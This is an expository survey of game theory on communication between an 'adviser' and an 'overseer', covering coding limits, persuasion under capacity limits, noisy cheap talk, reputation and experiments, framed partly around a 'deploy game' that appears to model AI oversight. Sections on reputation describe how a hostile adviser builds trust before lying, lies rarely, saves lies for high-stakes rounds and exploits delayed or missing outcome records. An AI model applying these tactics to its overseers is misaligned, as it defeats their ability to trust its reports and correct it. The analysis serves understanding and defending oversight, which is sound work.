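Coding several states together helps even in a short block. With two bits for four rounds, the adviser can use one bit to report the fourth state and the other to report which state is more common in the first three rounds. The overseer guesses that state in all three and is right in three quarters of them on average. Over all four rounds, he is right 81% of the time.

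For longer blocks, we can find the ceiling on the overseer's accuracy by counting. There are 2^100 possible sequences of states in 100 rounds, and fifty bits allow 2^50 different messages. Each message leads the overseer to one sequence of guesses, so each sequence of guesses must cover about 2^50 sequences of states. About that many sequences differ from any given one in 12 places or fewer. At best, the overseer will therefore be wrong in about 12 rounds out of 100, and the share of wrong guesses falls towards 11% as the blocks get longer. Claude Shannon showed that there are codes that come as close to this ceiling as we like.

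The same formula covers a noisy channel if R stands for its capacity per round. A channel that flips each bit with probability ε has a capacity of 1 − H(ε) bits per use. If it flips 11% of bits and the adviser can use it once per round, the capacity is half a bit per round. The adviser then needs no code, because sending each state unchanged already makes the overseer right 89% of the time.

### Whether both players will keep to the code

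Engineers usually assume that both ends of a channel follow the agreed code. In *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels*, Hernández and von Stengel (2012) ask whether two players would want to follow it. In their game, both players earn something only if the overseer identifies the state correctly, though they may value success in a given state differently.

The adviser can still have a reason to deviate from the agreed code. On a channel with three symbols, the code may assign a state a symbol that gets through less reliably than one it leaves unused. Hernández and von Stengel prove that the adviser has no reason to deviate if no change to a single codeword would make the overseer better off. They also prove that when the channel carries strings of bits with independent errors, every code is an equilibrium, provided that the overseer decodes optimally and breaks ties consistently.

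Two players with the same goal can get stuck with a bad code. Suppose the channel flips each bit with probability 0.1, and the adviser sends three bits to tell the overseer which of two equally likely states holds. If he sends 000 for one state and 111 for the other, the overseer can follow the majority of the bits he receives and be right 97% of the time. If he sends 000 and 001 instead, only the last bit matters, and the overseer is right 90% of the time. Neither player can improve on the worse code by changing only his own behaviour.

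### When every signal costs a correct move

Some advisers have no separate channel and can communicate only through their moves. Olivier Gossner, Penélope Hernández and Abraham Neyman solved this case for players with shared interests in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (2006). Cuff and Zhao's *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (2011) restates its main example and gives a shorter analysis.

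The adviser knows the entire future sequence of states, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. In each round, both players guess the state at the same time, and they score a point if both are right. They then see the state and each other's guesses. They can agree on a plan before the game, but once it starts the adviser can inform the overseer only through his guesses.

If the adviser always guesses correctly, the overseer learns nothing about future states and the pair averages 1/2 per round. They do better if the adviser uses the guess in each odd round to announce the next round's state. Both are then right by luck in a quarter of odd rounds and always right in even rounds, so they average 0.625 per round.

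A better plan uses blocks of three rounds. The overseer guesses the block's more common state in every round. Three quarters of blocks are mixed, and in those he is wrong in one round. The players lose that point whatever the adviser guesses, so the adviser uses his guess in that round to announce the overseer's guess for the next block. When all three states are the same, the adviser signals in the last round and risks losing that point. The players score 2 points in a mixed block and 2.5 on average in a uniform one, or about 0.71 per round overall.

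The limit for all such plans comes from an information constraint. Write X for the state, A for the adviser's guess and B for the overseer's. Cuff and Zhao show that the players can achieve a pattern of guesses, as closely as they like, exactly when

H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B)

The left side is the uncertainty left about the adviser's guess once we know the state and the overseer's guess, which is how much information he can signal. The right side is the mutual information between the state and the overseer's guess, which is how much information the overseer needs. *Implicit Coordination in Two-Agent Team Problems; Application to Distributed Power Allocation* (2014) interprets a constraint of this kind as a comparison between the demand for information and the capacity of the medium, as in the ceiling above. Wittur (2018), in *Optimal use of communication resources with Markovian Payoff functions*,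 derives similar constraints for payoffs that depend on two consecutive rounds.

Let x be the share of rounds in which both players are right. The remaining rounds leave most room for signals if they divide equally between "only the adviser is wrong", "only the overseer is wrong" and "both are wrong". The constraint then becomes

H(x) + (1 − x) × log₂ 3 ≥ 1

The largest x that satisfies it is about 0.811, though Cuff and Zhao give 0.82. Each of the other three outcomes occurs in about 6% of rounds, so each player is right about 87% of the time.

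At this limit, the adviser conveys about 0.45 bits per round. About 0.13 of them come from rounds in which the overseer is wrong, where the adviser can signal without losing any payoff. The other 0.33 or so come from rounds in which the overseer is right, where the adviser has to make deliberate mistakes to signal, about six per 100 rounds overall.

With a separate channel, the players would need only 0.30 bits per round to reach the same score, because the adviser could always guess correctly. *Coordination in distributed networks via coded actions with application to power control* (2015) gives two reasons why signalling through moves differs from using a separate channel. The adviser can't choose his signals freely, because they are also his moves, and what gets through depends on the state and on what the overseer does.

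Cuff and Zhao also find that the limit stays the same if the overseer sees the adviser's guesses but never learns the past states. The plan with blocks of three would fail in this case because the overseer could not tell which guess was the signal, but a different code reaches the same limit.

### A committed adviser with a budget of bits

When the adviser's and overseer's interests differ, the adviser decides how to use the limited capacity. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, Maël Le Treust and Tristan Tomala consider an adviser who faces n copies of the same decision problem, with independent states. He sees all the states and may use a channel k times to inform the overseer, who then chooses an action for each problem. The adviser commits in advance to a rule for what to send.

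Let c be the capacity available per problem, which is k/n times the capacity of one use. Let u be the adviser's payoff at each of the overseer's possible beliefs, given how the overseer then acts. The adviser can never average more than

V(c) = max over splits of the sum over s of weight(s) × u(posterior(s))

where the split may carry at most c bits:

H(prior) − sum over s of weight(s) × H(posterior(s)) ≤ c

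Without the second line, this is the concave envelope of u. Le Treust and Tomala prove that V(c) is an upper bound for any number of problems and that the adviser can come arbitrarily close to it when there are many. A strategic overseer works out his own beliefs from everything he receives, so the proof has to show that these beliefs are close to the intended ones in nearly all the problems. Shannon's codes alone don't guarantee this, because they assume an overseer who simply accepts the decoded message.

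The main example is a firm that wants investors to approve as many projects as possible. Each project is good or bad with equal odds. An approved project earns the investors 1 if it is good and loses them 7 if it is bad, so they approve only projects they think are at least 7/8 likely to be good. With one clear message per project, the firm recommends every good project and one bad project in seven. The investors then approve 4/7 of all projects.

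Suppose the board allows only half as many messages as there are projects. If the firm presents half the projects in the same way and ignores the rest, it wins approval for 2/7 of them. It does better by grouping the projects in pairs and sending one message per pair. It always recommends a pair if both projects are good, and does so one time in six if exactly one is good. This means it recommends a third of all pairs. Each project in a recommended pair is good with probability 7/8, so the investors approve both.

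With larger groups, the approval rate rises towards a limit of 0.519. The firm leaves the investors with a belief of either 7/8 or about 0.095, the lowest that half a bit of information allows.

| What the firm may send | Share of projects approved | Investors' gain per project |
|---|---|---|
| One message per project | 0.571 | 0 |
| Half as many, projects handled singly | 0.286 | 0 |
| Half as many, projects in pairs | 0.333 | 0 |
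| Half as many, very large groups | 0.519 | 0 |

The investors gain nothing on average in any of these cases, because an approved project has a 1/8 chance of losing 7 and a 7/8 chance of earning 1. Yet the unlimited scheme gives them about 0.69 bits per project, more than two thirds of the full information. If the firm shared their interests, half a bit per project would let them earn about 0.35 per project, compared with 0.5 with full knowledge. The firm would recommend about 35% of projects, and nearly all of those would be good.

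Le Treust and Tomala also calculate what capacity is worth to the adviser. They write the same maximum as

V(c) = min over t ≥ 0 of [cav(u + tH)(prior) − t × (H(prior) − c)]

The best t is the shadow price of capacity, which is the adviser's gain per bit from a small increase in capacity. Raising a belief from 1/2 to 7/8 takes about 0.46 bits, so when the firm has very few bits per project, each additional bit wins it about 2.2 more approvals. At half a bit per project, each additional bit wins about 0.41 more, and beyond 0.69 bits per project it wins none. The extra bits are worth nothing to the investors at any of these capacities.

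One budget of bits can also cover several types of problem, as long as each type occurs often. The adviser will then use his bits on the problems where they raise his own payoff most, which may not be the ones where the overseer most needs them.

Linking problems matters most when the channel is noisy. If the firm may send one bit per project but the channel flips a quarter of the bits, no message about a single project can raise the investors' belief above 3/4, so they approve nothing. Coding many projects together lets the firm win approval for 29.8% of them over the same channel. The paper leaves open how well an adviser could do if the states were correlated over time, as in a Markov chain.

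### The deploy game with a narrow channel

We apply the theorem to the game in which the overseer may deploy, block or review. Suppose each round is independently safe or unsafe with equal odds, and the adviser sees the states of a long block of rounds in advance. The table compares an adviser who commits to the rule that is best for himself with one who wants what the overseer wants.

| Bits per round | Self-interested adviser's payoff | Overseer's payoff with that adviser | Overseer's payoff with an adviser who shares his interests |
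|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.19 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.46 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

With 0.19 bits per round, the self-interested adviser moves the overseer's belief to 3/4 or 1/4 in every round. This doesn't help an overseer who can review, but the adviser gets a payoff of 1.5, the same as he would get from full honesty. An adviser on the overseer's side would use his bits in only about a third of the rounds, making the overseer roughly 92% sure of the state in those rounds and letting him review in the others.

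As the channel widens from 0.19 to 0.46 bits, the adviser uses the extra capacity to make "unsafe" reports more reliable, which lets him say "safe" more often. The overseer gains 1/12 from this. Widening the channel further doesn't help the overseer, because the adviser already has all the capacity he wants.

### Small vocabularies

A cap on the number of messages works differently from a cap on bits. A bank with five grades limits its loan officers to five messages, but any one grade could reveal a borrower's condition exactly. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies a single decision in which the adviser commits to a rule for sending messages and has only k of them. His best payoff is the highest weighted average he can get by splitting the overseer's prior belief into at most k posteriors.

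They find that when the adviser has k messages, one more can raise his payoff, measured from his worst outcome, by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message can therefore at most triple his payoff, and an eleventh can add at most 22%. To see why, suppose he has k + 1 messages. The two that contribute least to his payoff together account for at most 2/(k + 1) of it. He could merge them into one and lose no more than they contributed.

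Aybas and Turkel solve one class of problems completely. The overseer has a safe default and one risky action suited to each state, and he takes a risky action only if he believes its state has probability at least T. The adviser gets 1 from any risky action and 0 from the default. Let S(k) be the total prior probability of the k most likely states. The adviser's best payoff is 1 if S(k) is at least T, and S(k − 1)/T otherwise.

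Suppose three states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and T is 0.8. With two messages, S(2) is 3/4, which is less than T, so the adviser can't make both messages persuasive. Instead, he uses one message that leaves the overseer 80% sure of the likeliest state. He sends it 5/8 of the time, and the overseer takes the risky action whenever he does. With a third message, the adviser can get the overseer to take a risky action every time.

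The overseer may gain nothing from that third message. Here a correct risky action gives him 1/4 and a wrong one gives him −1, so he expects 0 from acting when he is exactly 80% sure. With three messages, the adviser could reveal the state, which would give the overseer 1/4. But the adviser does just as well by keeping him exactly 80% sure after every message, and then the overseer still gets 0.

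When the adviser can send only a few different messages, the overseer learns least about rare states. The adviser uses his messages for the most likely states and mixes the others in with them as far as the overseer's threshold allows. Aybas and Turkel point out that he will therefore say too little about unlikely risks. An overseer who cares mainly about rare dangers can't rely on a short list of grades to reveal them unless he reserves one for them and can make the adviser use it.

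As evidence from practice, Aybas and Turkel cite a 2012 study by Griffin and Tang of 916 collateralised debt obligations, bundles of debt that banks sold to investors in slices. One credit rating agency gave its top grade, AAA, to an average of 75.5% of each deal, although its own model implied 63.4%. Among AAA slices issued before April 2007, 1.3% met the agency's published default standard for AAA, and 92.5% met only the standard for the grade below.

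These figures fit an adviser who awards his best grade as loosely as he can, but they don't show that the model explains the ratings. In the model, investors know how loosely the agency awards each grade and allow for it. Investors who believed the published standards would have bought the same slices, but would have expected to do better than they did.

### Why losing some messages can help

Noise lowers a channel's capacity, but under cheap talk it can also make an adviser more willing to reveal what he knows. In an early example that Roger Myerson gave in 1991, an adviser has a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time, and he sends it in only one of two states. If no pigeon arrives, the overseer can't tell whether it got lost or never left, and this doubt allows communication that reliable messages would not.

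*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds transmission errors to Crawford and Sobel's game. With a bias of 0.1 and a perfect channel, the adviser can send at most two distinct reports, one for states below 0.3 and one for states above it. If one message in 126 is lost, the adviser stays silent when the state is below 0.04, sends one message when it is between 0.04 and 0.32, and sends another when it is higher.

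After silence, the overseer knows that the state is probably very low but that a message may have been lost. He picks 0.10, compared with the 0.02 he would pick if he could trust the channel. He picks 0.18 after the lower message and 0.66 after the higher one. An adviser who sees a state of exactly 0.04 wants the overseer to pick 0.14, halfway between 0.10 and 0.18, so he is willing to stay silent. With a perfect channel, the overseer would pick 0.02 after silence, so the adviser would rather send the lower message.

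The overseer loses some information when messages are lost, and he also has to hedge when he hears nothing. The finer reports slightly outweigh both losses. The remaining share of the variance falls from 37% to 36%, the same improvement that Krishna and Morgan achieved with a longer conversation. The best possible error rate here is 1 in 126, and no neutral mediator could do better.

Noise matters more when the bias is large. At a bias of 1/4, the adviser can convey nothing over a perfect channel. If the channel loses one message in ten, he can stay silent when the state is below 1/6 and send a message otherwise, which removes a quarter of the variance. Blume and colleagues show that a small amount of noise helps both players at almost every bias below 1/2. The exceptions are isolated values such as 1/8, where the best equilibrium without noise is already as good as any that a mediator could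 achieve.

In the deploy game, an unreliable post could replace the overseer's mediator if it lost 60% of "safe" reports and 20% of "unsafe" ones. The overseer would treat silence like the mediator's advice to review, so the adviser would again have no reason to lie and the overseer would again earn 0.90. The loss rates have to differ because, if they were equal, the adviser would do better to report "safe" in either state.

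Noise of this kind cannot help an adviser who can commit to a reporting rule. Le Treust and Tomala note that he could build the same errors into his rule, so he would already have added them if they were useful to him. An adviser who can't commit can't do this, because once he has seen the state he would choose which reports to lose.

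## Doubt about the adviser's motives

An overseer often doesn't know which mistakes the adviser would like him to make. For example, a patient may not know whether a surgeon recommends an operation because it will help or because it pays well. The overseer then has to learn about the adviser's motives as well as the state, mainly from how the adviser's past advice turned out.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) introduced the standard model of this problem. The adviser is either a friend, who shares the overseer's interests and tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the overseer wants. After each decision, the overseer learns the true state and updates his trust, which is the probability he assigns to the adviser being a friend.

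### An enemy who behaves like a friend

A version with two decisions shows how the theory works. Each time, the state is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the overseer must deploy or block. The small decision, with a stake of 1, comes before the large one, with a stake of 3. The overseer earns the stake if he deploys in a safe state or blocks in an unsafe one. Otherwise, an enemy earns it. Suppose 80% of advisers are friends.

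An enemy who lies about the small decision earns 1, but the overseer then sees the state and learns that the adviser is an enemy. The overseer ignores the adviser from then on and guesses, so the enemy expects half of the remaining 3, for a total of 2.5. An enemy who tells the truth about the small decision earns nothing from it, but the overseer still sees an 80% chance that the adviser is not an enemy and follows the advice on the large decision, where the enemy lies and earns 3. The advice is therefore always right on the small decision and right 80% of the time on the large one.

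If both stakes are 1, the enemy gets 1.5 by lying at once and only 1 by waiting, so he lies at once. He waits only if the later stake is more than twice the earlier one.

With stakes of 1 and 3, the overseer learns nothing about the adviser's motives from truthful advice on the small decision, because a friend and a patient enemy would both give it. He would prefer that an enemy lie early. If enemies wait until the large decision to lie, he expects a total of 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4. If they always lie about the small decision, he expects 0.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, because he knows before the large decision whether to trust the adviser.

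A longer trial can force the enemy to show himself. Suppose n decisions with a stake of 1 come before a final one with a stake of X. An enemy who waits for the final decision earns X. If he lies at the start, he earns 1 and then half of everything that follows, so waiting is better only if

X > 1 + (n − 1)/2 + X/2, or X > n + 1

If the final decision has a stake of 10, an enemy will give honest advice on eight small decisions first, but not on ten. Each honest answer lowers his payoff by 1/2 compared with being ignored, and after enough of them, misleading the overseer on the final decision is no longer worth the loss. A trial can expose him this way only if he dislikes helping with the small decisions. If he doesn't care about them, honesty doesn't lower his payoff, and no trial will expose him, however long.

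An adviser who is probably an enemy can still be useful while he is trying to gain trust. Suppose only 40% of advisers are friends, and the stakes are again 1 for the small decision and 3 for the large one. If enemies always told the truth about the small decision, a correct report would leave the overseer's trust at 40%, and she would not follow the advice on the large one. In equilibrium, enemies tell the truth about the small decision with probability 2/3. A correct report then raises trust to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5, just enough for the overseer to be willing to follow the advice on the large decision. Advice on the small decision is right 80% of the time, but advice on the large one is worth nothing on average.

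*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) applies Sobel's idea to politics, where spies, negotiators and coalition partners all depend on people whose motives they can't see. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to manage a source of secret intelligence, say that such models usually have a period of building trust followed by a period of exploiting it.

### Late, unreliable and missing outcomes

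The enemy told the truth about the small decision because the overseer would otherwise have caught him before the large one. The table shows how the same game, where the stakes are 1 and 3 and 80% of advisers are friends, changes as the overseer's information about outcomes gets worse. Without an adviser, the overseer would expect a payoff of 2.

| What the overseer sees | Advice right on the small decision | Advice right on the large decision | Overseer's expected total |
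|---|---|---|---|
| The state, right after each decision | 100% | 80% | 3.40 |
| The same, but 5% of the records are wrong | 97% | 80% | 3.37 |
| The state, but only if he deployed | 90% | 80% | 3.30 |
| The state after each decision, but 25% of the records are wrong | 80% | 80% | 3.20 |
| Nothing until both decisions are over | 80% | 80% | 3.20 |

If the overseer learns nothing until both decisions are over, the enemy can lie twice and earn 4. Delay also weakens a longer trial, in which small decisions come before a final one with a stake of 10. If the overseer sees each outcome immediately, more than nine small decisions are enough to make an enemy lie at the start. If each outcome arrives three decisions late, the overseer needs more than 12, and the enemy will have lied four times before the overseer can react.

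If 5% of the records are wrong, a record that contradicts the adviser no longer proves that he lied. An enemy can then lie about the small decision one time in six, and a contradiction will lower the overseer's trust only to 50%. If he lied more often, the overseer would stop trusting him after a contradiction. Once more than a sixth of the records are wrong, he lies every time.

If the overseer sees the state only when he deploys, an enemy can call a safe system unsafe without being caught, because the overseer blocks it and never learns that it was safe. The enemy therefore says "unsafe" about the small decision whatever the state. Since friends also say "unsafe" half the time, this lowers the overseer's trust only to 2/3, and he still follows the adviser on the large decision. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) builds the same gap in observation into a model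 of AI confidence reports.

The overseer could test some warnings by deploying anyway. To stop the enemy from giving false warnings about the small decision, the overseer would have to ignore 40% of the warnings he gets about it. This would lower his average payoff by 0.2, while the false warnings lower it by only 0.1, so testing isn't worthwhile for one decision. It could be worthwhile if it also protected many later decisions.

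### Lies that look like honest mistakes

In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extend Sobel's model, where the adviser knows the state for certain, to advisers whose information is unreliable, such as corporate insiders and financial gurus. They find that an opportunistic adviser can then manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest, because an honest adviser would sometimes be wrong too.

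Suppose the adviser's information is right 75% of the time. A friend is right in 75% of rounds, and an enemy who always reports the opposite of what he sees is right in 25%. If the overseer starts out 80% sure that the adviser is a friend, one wrong report lowers this to 57%, and he will keep following the advice. If the adviser's information were perfect, one wrong report would lower it to zero.

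An enemy can keep the overseer's trust much longer by lying less often. The table shows roughly how long trust in an enemy takes to fall from 80% to 50%, assuming the overseer knows how often an enemy would lie and keeps a perfect record of outcomes.

| Share of rounds in which the enemy lies | Rounds until trust falls to 50% | Lies told by then |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/5 | 56 | 11 |
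| 1/10 | 217 | 22 |

An enemy adviser who halves an already low rate of lying lasts roughly four times as long before losing the overseer's trust, so he can tell twice as many lies. He can also save these lies for the rounds with the highest stakes. An overseer who looks only at the adviser's overall accuracy will be slow to notice. If the overseer keeps a separate record for important decisions, he will see that the adviser lies in every one of them and will stop trusting him after about three.

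### A friend who holds back the truth

Sobel, like Benabou and Laroque, assumes that a friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, lets the friend choose what to say, and finds that he may lie to protect his reputation. This friend wants exactly what the overseer wants, and he cares about his reputation only because he wants the overseer to listen to him later.

Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on a scheme that is equally likely to work or fail. He does best to set spending, on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to his probability that it will work. The adviser has evidence that is right 75% of the time. A friendly adviser wants the minister to get the decision right, but a biased one always wants more spending, perhaps because he works for a firm that would receive the money. After the decision, everybody sees whether the scheme worked, and the minister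 then consults the same adviser about another scheme.

Suppose that friends always answer honestly, that biased advisers always say "it will work", and that the minister starts with 80% trust. If the adviser says "it will work", trust falls to 75% if he is right and to 50% if he is wrong. If he says "it will fail", trust rises to 100% even if the scheme works, because a biased adviser would never have said so. Biased advisers may sometimes say "it will fail" to gain trust, which makes these changes less extreme. Morris proves that whenever the advice is at all informative, saying what a biased adviser wants to say still lowers trust, even if it turns out to be true.

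A friend with good evidence for the scheme can therefore either say so, which improves this decision but makes the minister less willing to believe him next time, or say "it will fail" and keep the minister's trust. If a biased adviser cares equally about the two decisions, a friend with 80% trust will tell the truth unless the next decision matters to him about 34 times as much as this one. The ratio falls to 12 with 50% trust and to about 7 with 20% trust, so the friends the minister trusts least are the most tempted to hide good evidence. A ratio of 12 is not extreme, because the "next decision" may stand for a long series of later ones.

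The problem gets worse once friends start to hide their evidence. The minister then learns less from "It will fail", so a friend does less harm to the present decision by saying it falsely. The minister also becomes more suspicious of an adviser who says "It will work", because fewer friends say it. If the next decision matters enough, there is no informative equilibrium. Friends and biased advisers both babble, and the minister learns nothing about the scheme or the adviser.

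Morris points out that advice is lost in this way only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones, so losing it does the least harm. Concern for reputation can also make biased advisers more honest, and it lets the overseer learn whom to trust. These benefits may be larger or smaller than the harm done when advisers who share the overseer's interests keep quiet. In some cases, the overseer would do better if he could promise not to hold present advice against the adviser later, or if a successor who knew nothing about that advice made the next decision.

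The result depends on the kind of bias the overseer suspects. If he fears that the adviser is an outright enemy, as in Sobel's model, a friendly adviser loses no reputation by telling the truth. The same is true if he suspects two equally likely biases in opposite directions and the adviser can make only two reports. With more possible reports, friendly advisers avoid the extremes and cluster in the middle.

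Better evidence about what the adviser knew helps more reliably. If the adviser knows the state exactly, the overseer can treat any false report as proof of bias, and then all advisers can be honest if they care enough about the future. Reputation can also keep an adviser honest if he can later prove what he saw. Expert judgement is more difficult because nobody can check afterwards whether the expert believed what he said.

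A longer relationship doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Honest advice would eventually earn a friend a good reputation, but if he is very patient, the loss from misleading the overseer once is small compared with the benefit of getting that reputation sooner. Morris gives a case in which the friend is almost perfectly patient and the biased adviser is very impatient, yet there is no equilibrium of a certain natural kind in which the friend always tells the truth.

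### When reputation replaces commitment

A selfish adviser can also profit from the overseer's doubt. In the deploy game with review, the adviser can get a payoff of 1 from a single message and 5/3 with full commitment. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser is bound by a fixed rule, such as calling every safe round and one in ten unsafe rounds "safe". A selfish adviser can follow the same rule and wait for the overseer to believe it.

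Suppose the overseer sees the state after every round and always does what is best for him in that round. If the adviser follows the rule, "safe" reports are true 91% of the time. If the overseer refuses to deploy after a "safe" report, he must expect such reports to be true less than 75% of the time. The outcomes will then fit the rule better than they fit his expectations, so he will tend to become more confident that the adviser is following it.

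We can measure this rise by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, which starts at log₂(1/100), or about −6.6. The logarithm rises by at least 0.066 on average in each round in which the overseer would not follow the advice, and it does not fall on average in the other rounds. A probability can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can't exceed 0. On average, there can therefore be at most 6.6/0.066, or about 100, rounds in which the overseer would not follow the advice. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied reputations under imperfect observation in 1992.

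| Share of unsafe rounds the rule calls safe | Adviser's payoff once the overseer follows | Overseer's payoff once he follows | Most rounds he can hold out, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 32 |
| 1/10 | 1.55 | 0.95 | 101 |
| 1/5 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 380 |
| 3/10 | 1.65 | 0.85 | 7,100 |

If the adviser is patient enough, even 7,100 bad rounds barely affect his average, so he can secure nearly 5/3 as long as the overseer gives some probability to rules close to the adviser's best rule. Best and Quigley's long-lived adviser, whose motives the overseers knew, could match his commitment payoff only if the best rule was honest. A small doubt about whether the adviser is free to lie removes that limit. The overseer gains less, because his payoff falls towards 5/6 as the adviser follows rules that are better for the adviser.

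The argument fails if the overseer never sees the state. Suppose the adviser is selfish and says "safe" at random in 55% of rounds, the same share as under the one-in-ten rule. The overseer then can't use the messages alone to distinguish this adviser from one who follows the rule, so he still assigns the rule a probability of 1%. He reviews in every round, and the adviser earns 0 whatever the message, so this is an equilibrium. Frequency checks don't help, because a random adviser also passes them.

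The overseer's patience also matters. The calculation assumed that he thinks only about the present round, which is reasonable for a series of overseers who each serve briefly. A patient overseer might refuse to deploy even when he believes a "safe" report, hoping to force the adviser to follow a more honest rule.

Cripps and Thomas study two patient players in *Some asymptotic results in discounted repeated games of one-sided incomplete information*. Only the adviser's payoffs are uncertain, so the state in their model is his motive. If he is far more patient than the overseer, even a slight doubt about his motive can abruptly change which payoffs are possible. If the two are equally patient, a slight doubt changes the possible payoffs much less. As Pęski describes the result, when one motive is nearly certain, the possible payoffs for the overseer and for an adviser with that motive are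 close to those of a game without doubt. Games without doubt usually have many equilibria, some good for the adviser and some good for the overseer, so a slight doubt no longer guarantees the adviser his commitment payoff.

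## Experiments: how much people and AI judges learn from one adviser

Most of the games above have several equilibria, and theory rarely settles which one the players will reach. Experimenters can find out by paying people to play. Their results are easier to compare if we work out how much of the overseer's information gap the adviser closed:

share of gap closed = (payoff with the adviser − payoff without him) / (payoff with full information − payoff without him)

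In the deploy game, for example, a single cheap-talk message can close at most a third of the gap.

### One message between strangers

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In three sessions of about 30 players each, a computer drew one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the adviser. He sent a number to the overseer, who then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. If the state was s and the overseer chose a, the overseer earned

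110 − 10 × |s − a|^1.4

points. The adviser's points followed the same formula with s + b in place of s, where b was his bias. Everyone knew the payoffs and saw the true state after each round, as the theory's more favourable versions assume. But no two people met twice, so nobody could reward or punish a particular partner.

An overseer who ignored every message and always chose 5 would average 71.6 points, and one who knew the state would earn 110. The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium.

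| Bias b | Correlation of message with state, predicted | Correlation of message with state, actual | Gap closed, predicted | Gap closed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 100% | 79% |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 62% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 41% | 32% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0% | −15% |

The advisers conveyed less information as their bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias except the smallest, they revealed more than any equilibrium allows, which Cai and Wang call overcommunication. This did not help the overseers, who closed less of the gap than predicted at all four biases. At a bias of 4, they averaged 65.8 points, about six fewer than they would have without reading any messages.

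They lost these points by trusting the adviser too much. When an adviser with a bias of 4 sent the number 5, the true state was actually 1 in 44% of cases, and the average true state was 3.25. An overseer who knew this would have chosen 3 and averaged about 80 points, while one who took the 5 literally would have averaged about 70.

Cai and Wang explain the pattern by sorting players into types. Some advisers always tell the truth, and some overseers always believe what they hear. At the next level of sophistication, the adviser names the number he wants the overseer to choose, and the overseer subtracts the bias from the number he hears. About three quarters of the players fit one of the types in this sequence. Random pairing matches some believers with liars and some sceptics with honest advisers, so much of the information in the messages is lost. Practice didn't clearly help, since a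 session of 31 rounds showed no steady movement towards equilibrium.

The advisers in this experiment could send only numbers, and it is hard to be vague with a number. This might have pushed them to exaggerate. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, checked this with 74 players in Pittsburgh. About half played with numbers only, and in the other sessions the advisers could type whatever they liked. The state lay between −100 and 100, the overseer lost a point for each unit by which he missed it, and the adviser wanted him to aim 40 or 80 units too high. An overseer who always chose 0 would miss by about 50 on average. Measured against that, Minozzi and Woon's estimates imply the following shares:

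| Adviser's bias | Gap closed with numbers | Gap closed with free text | Gap closed in the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26% | 41% | 18% |
| 80 | 1% | 6% | 0% |

So free text increased overcommunication. The overseers also did better than the theory predicts, unlike those in Cai and Wang's experiment, perhaps partly because each player kept the same role throughout. Part of the difference between the rows may come from practice, because everyone played the rounds with the larger bias first. In those rounds, free text mostly benefited the advisers, who were trying to mislead the overseers. It raised the advisers' pay by about $1.16 and the overseers' by $0.14, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

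Minozzi and Woon take two regularities from a survey of this literature by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim: a larger conflict of interest reduces how much information gets through, and players don't settle into the intervals of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. *Cheap Talk Games*, which repeated a 2010 experiment with players in Taiwan, supports the first finding but complicates the second. Players overcommunicated again, but their behaviour was closer to equilibrium when the game had three states instead of five. Some of the excess honesty may therefore come from the difficulty of the game.

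In theory, an adviser who commits to a binding rule for what he reports will be more informative if his messages can't be verified, but less informative if he can withhold evidence and not fake it. Without commitment, an overseer treats his silence as bad news, so he has to disclose nearly everything. A binding rule lets him avoid this. In laboratory experiments, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, found that people responded to commitment in both predicted directions, though some did not follow the theory's detailed predictions.

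### The same two people, round after round

*Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Wilson and Vespa, 2020) found that partners who meet repeatedly mostly babble, meaning that they send messages that don't depend on what they know. One might expect them to reveal more than strangers, who already reveal more than theory predicts.

Their game resembles the deploy game. An investment is good or bad with equal odds, the adviser knows which, and he recommends "invest" or "don't". The overseer then invests fully, partially or not at all. With the highest payoff set to 1, the main payoffs are as follows:

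| Overseer's action | Overseer's payoff if good | Overseer's payoff if bad | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full investment | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial investment | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| No investment | less than 2/3 | 1 | 0 |

Both players knew these payoffs and learned the true state at the end of each round. The state was drawn afresh each round, and the relationship continued with probability 3/4, so it lasted four rounds on average.

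In a single round, the adviser has no reason to admit that an investment is bad, because he would then lose even the partial investment he could get by babbling. Repetition can change this if the overseer gives up something in return for honest advice. Suppose the overseer invests fully when told "invest" and partially when told "don't", although he then knows he should not invest at all. Wilson and Vespa call this concession an information rent. If either player breaks the pattern, they both babble from then on.

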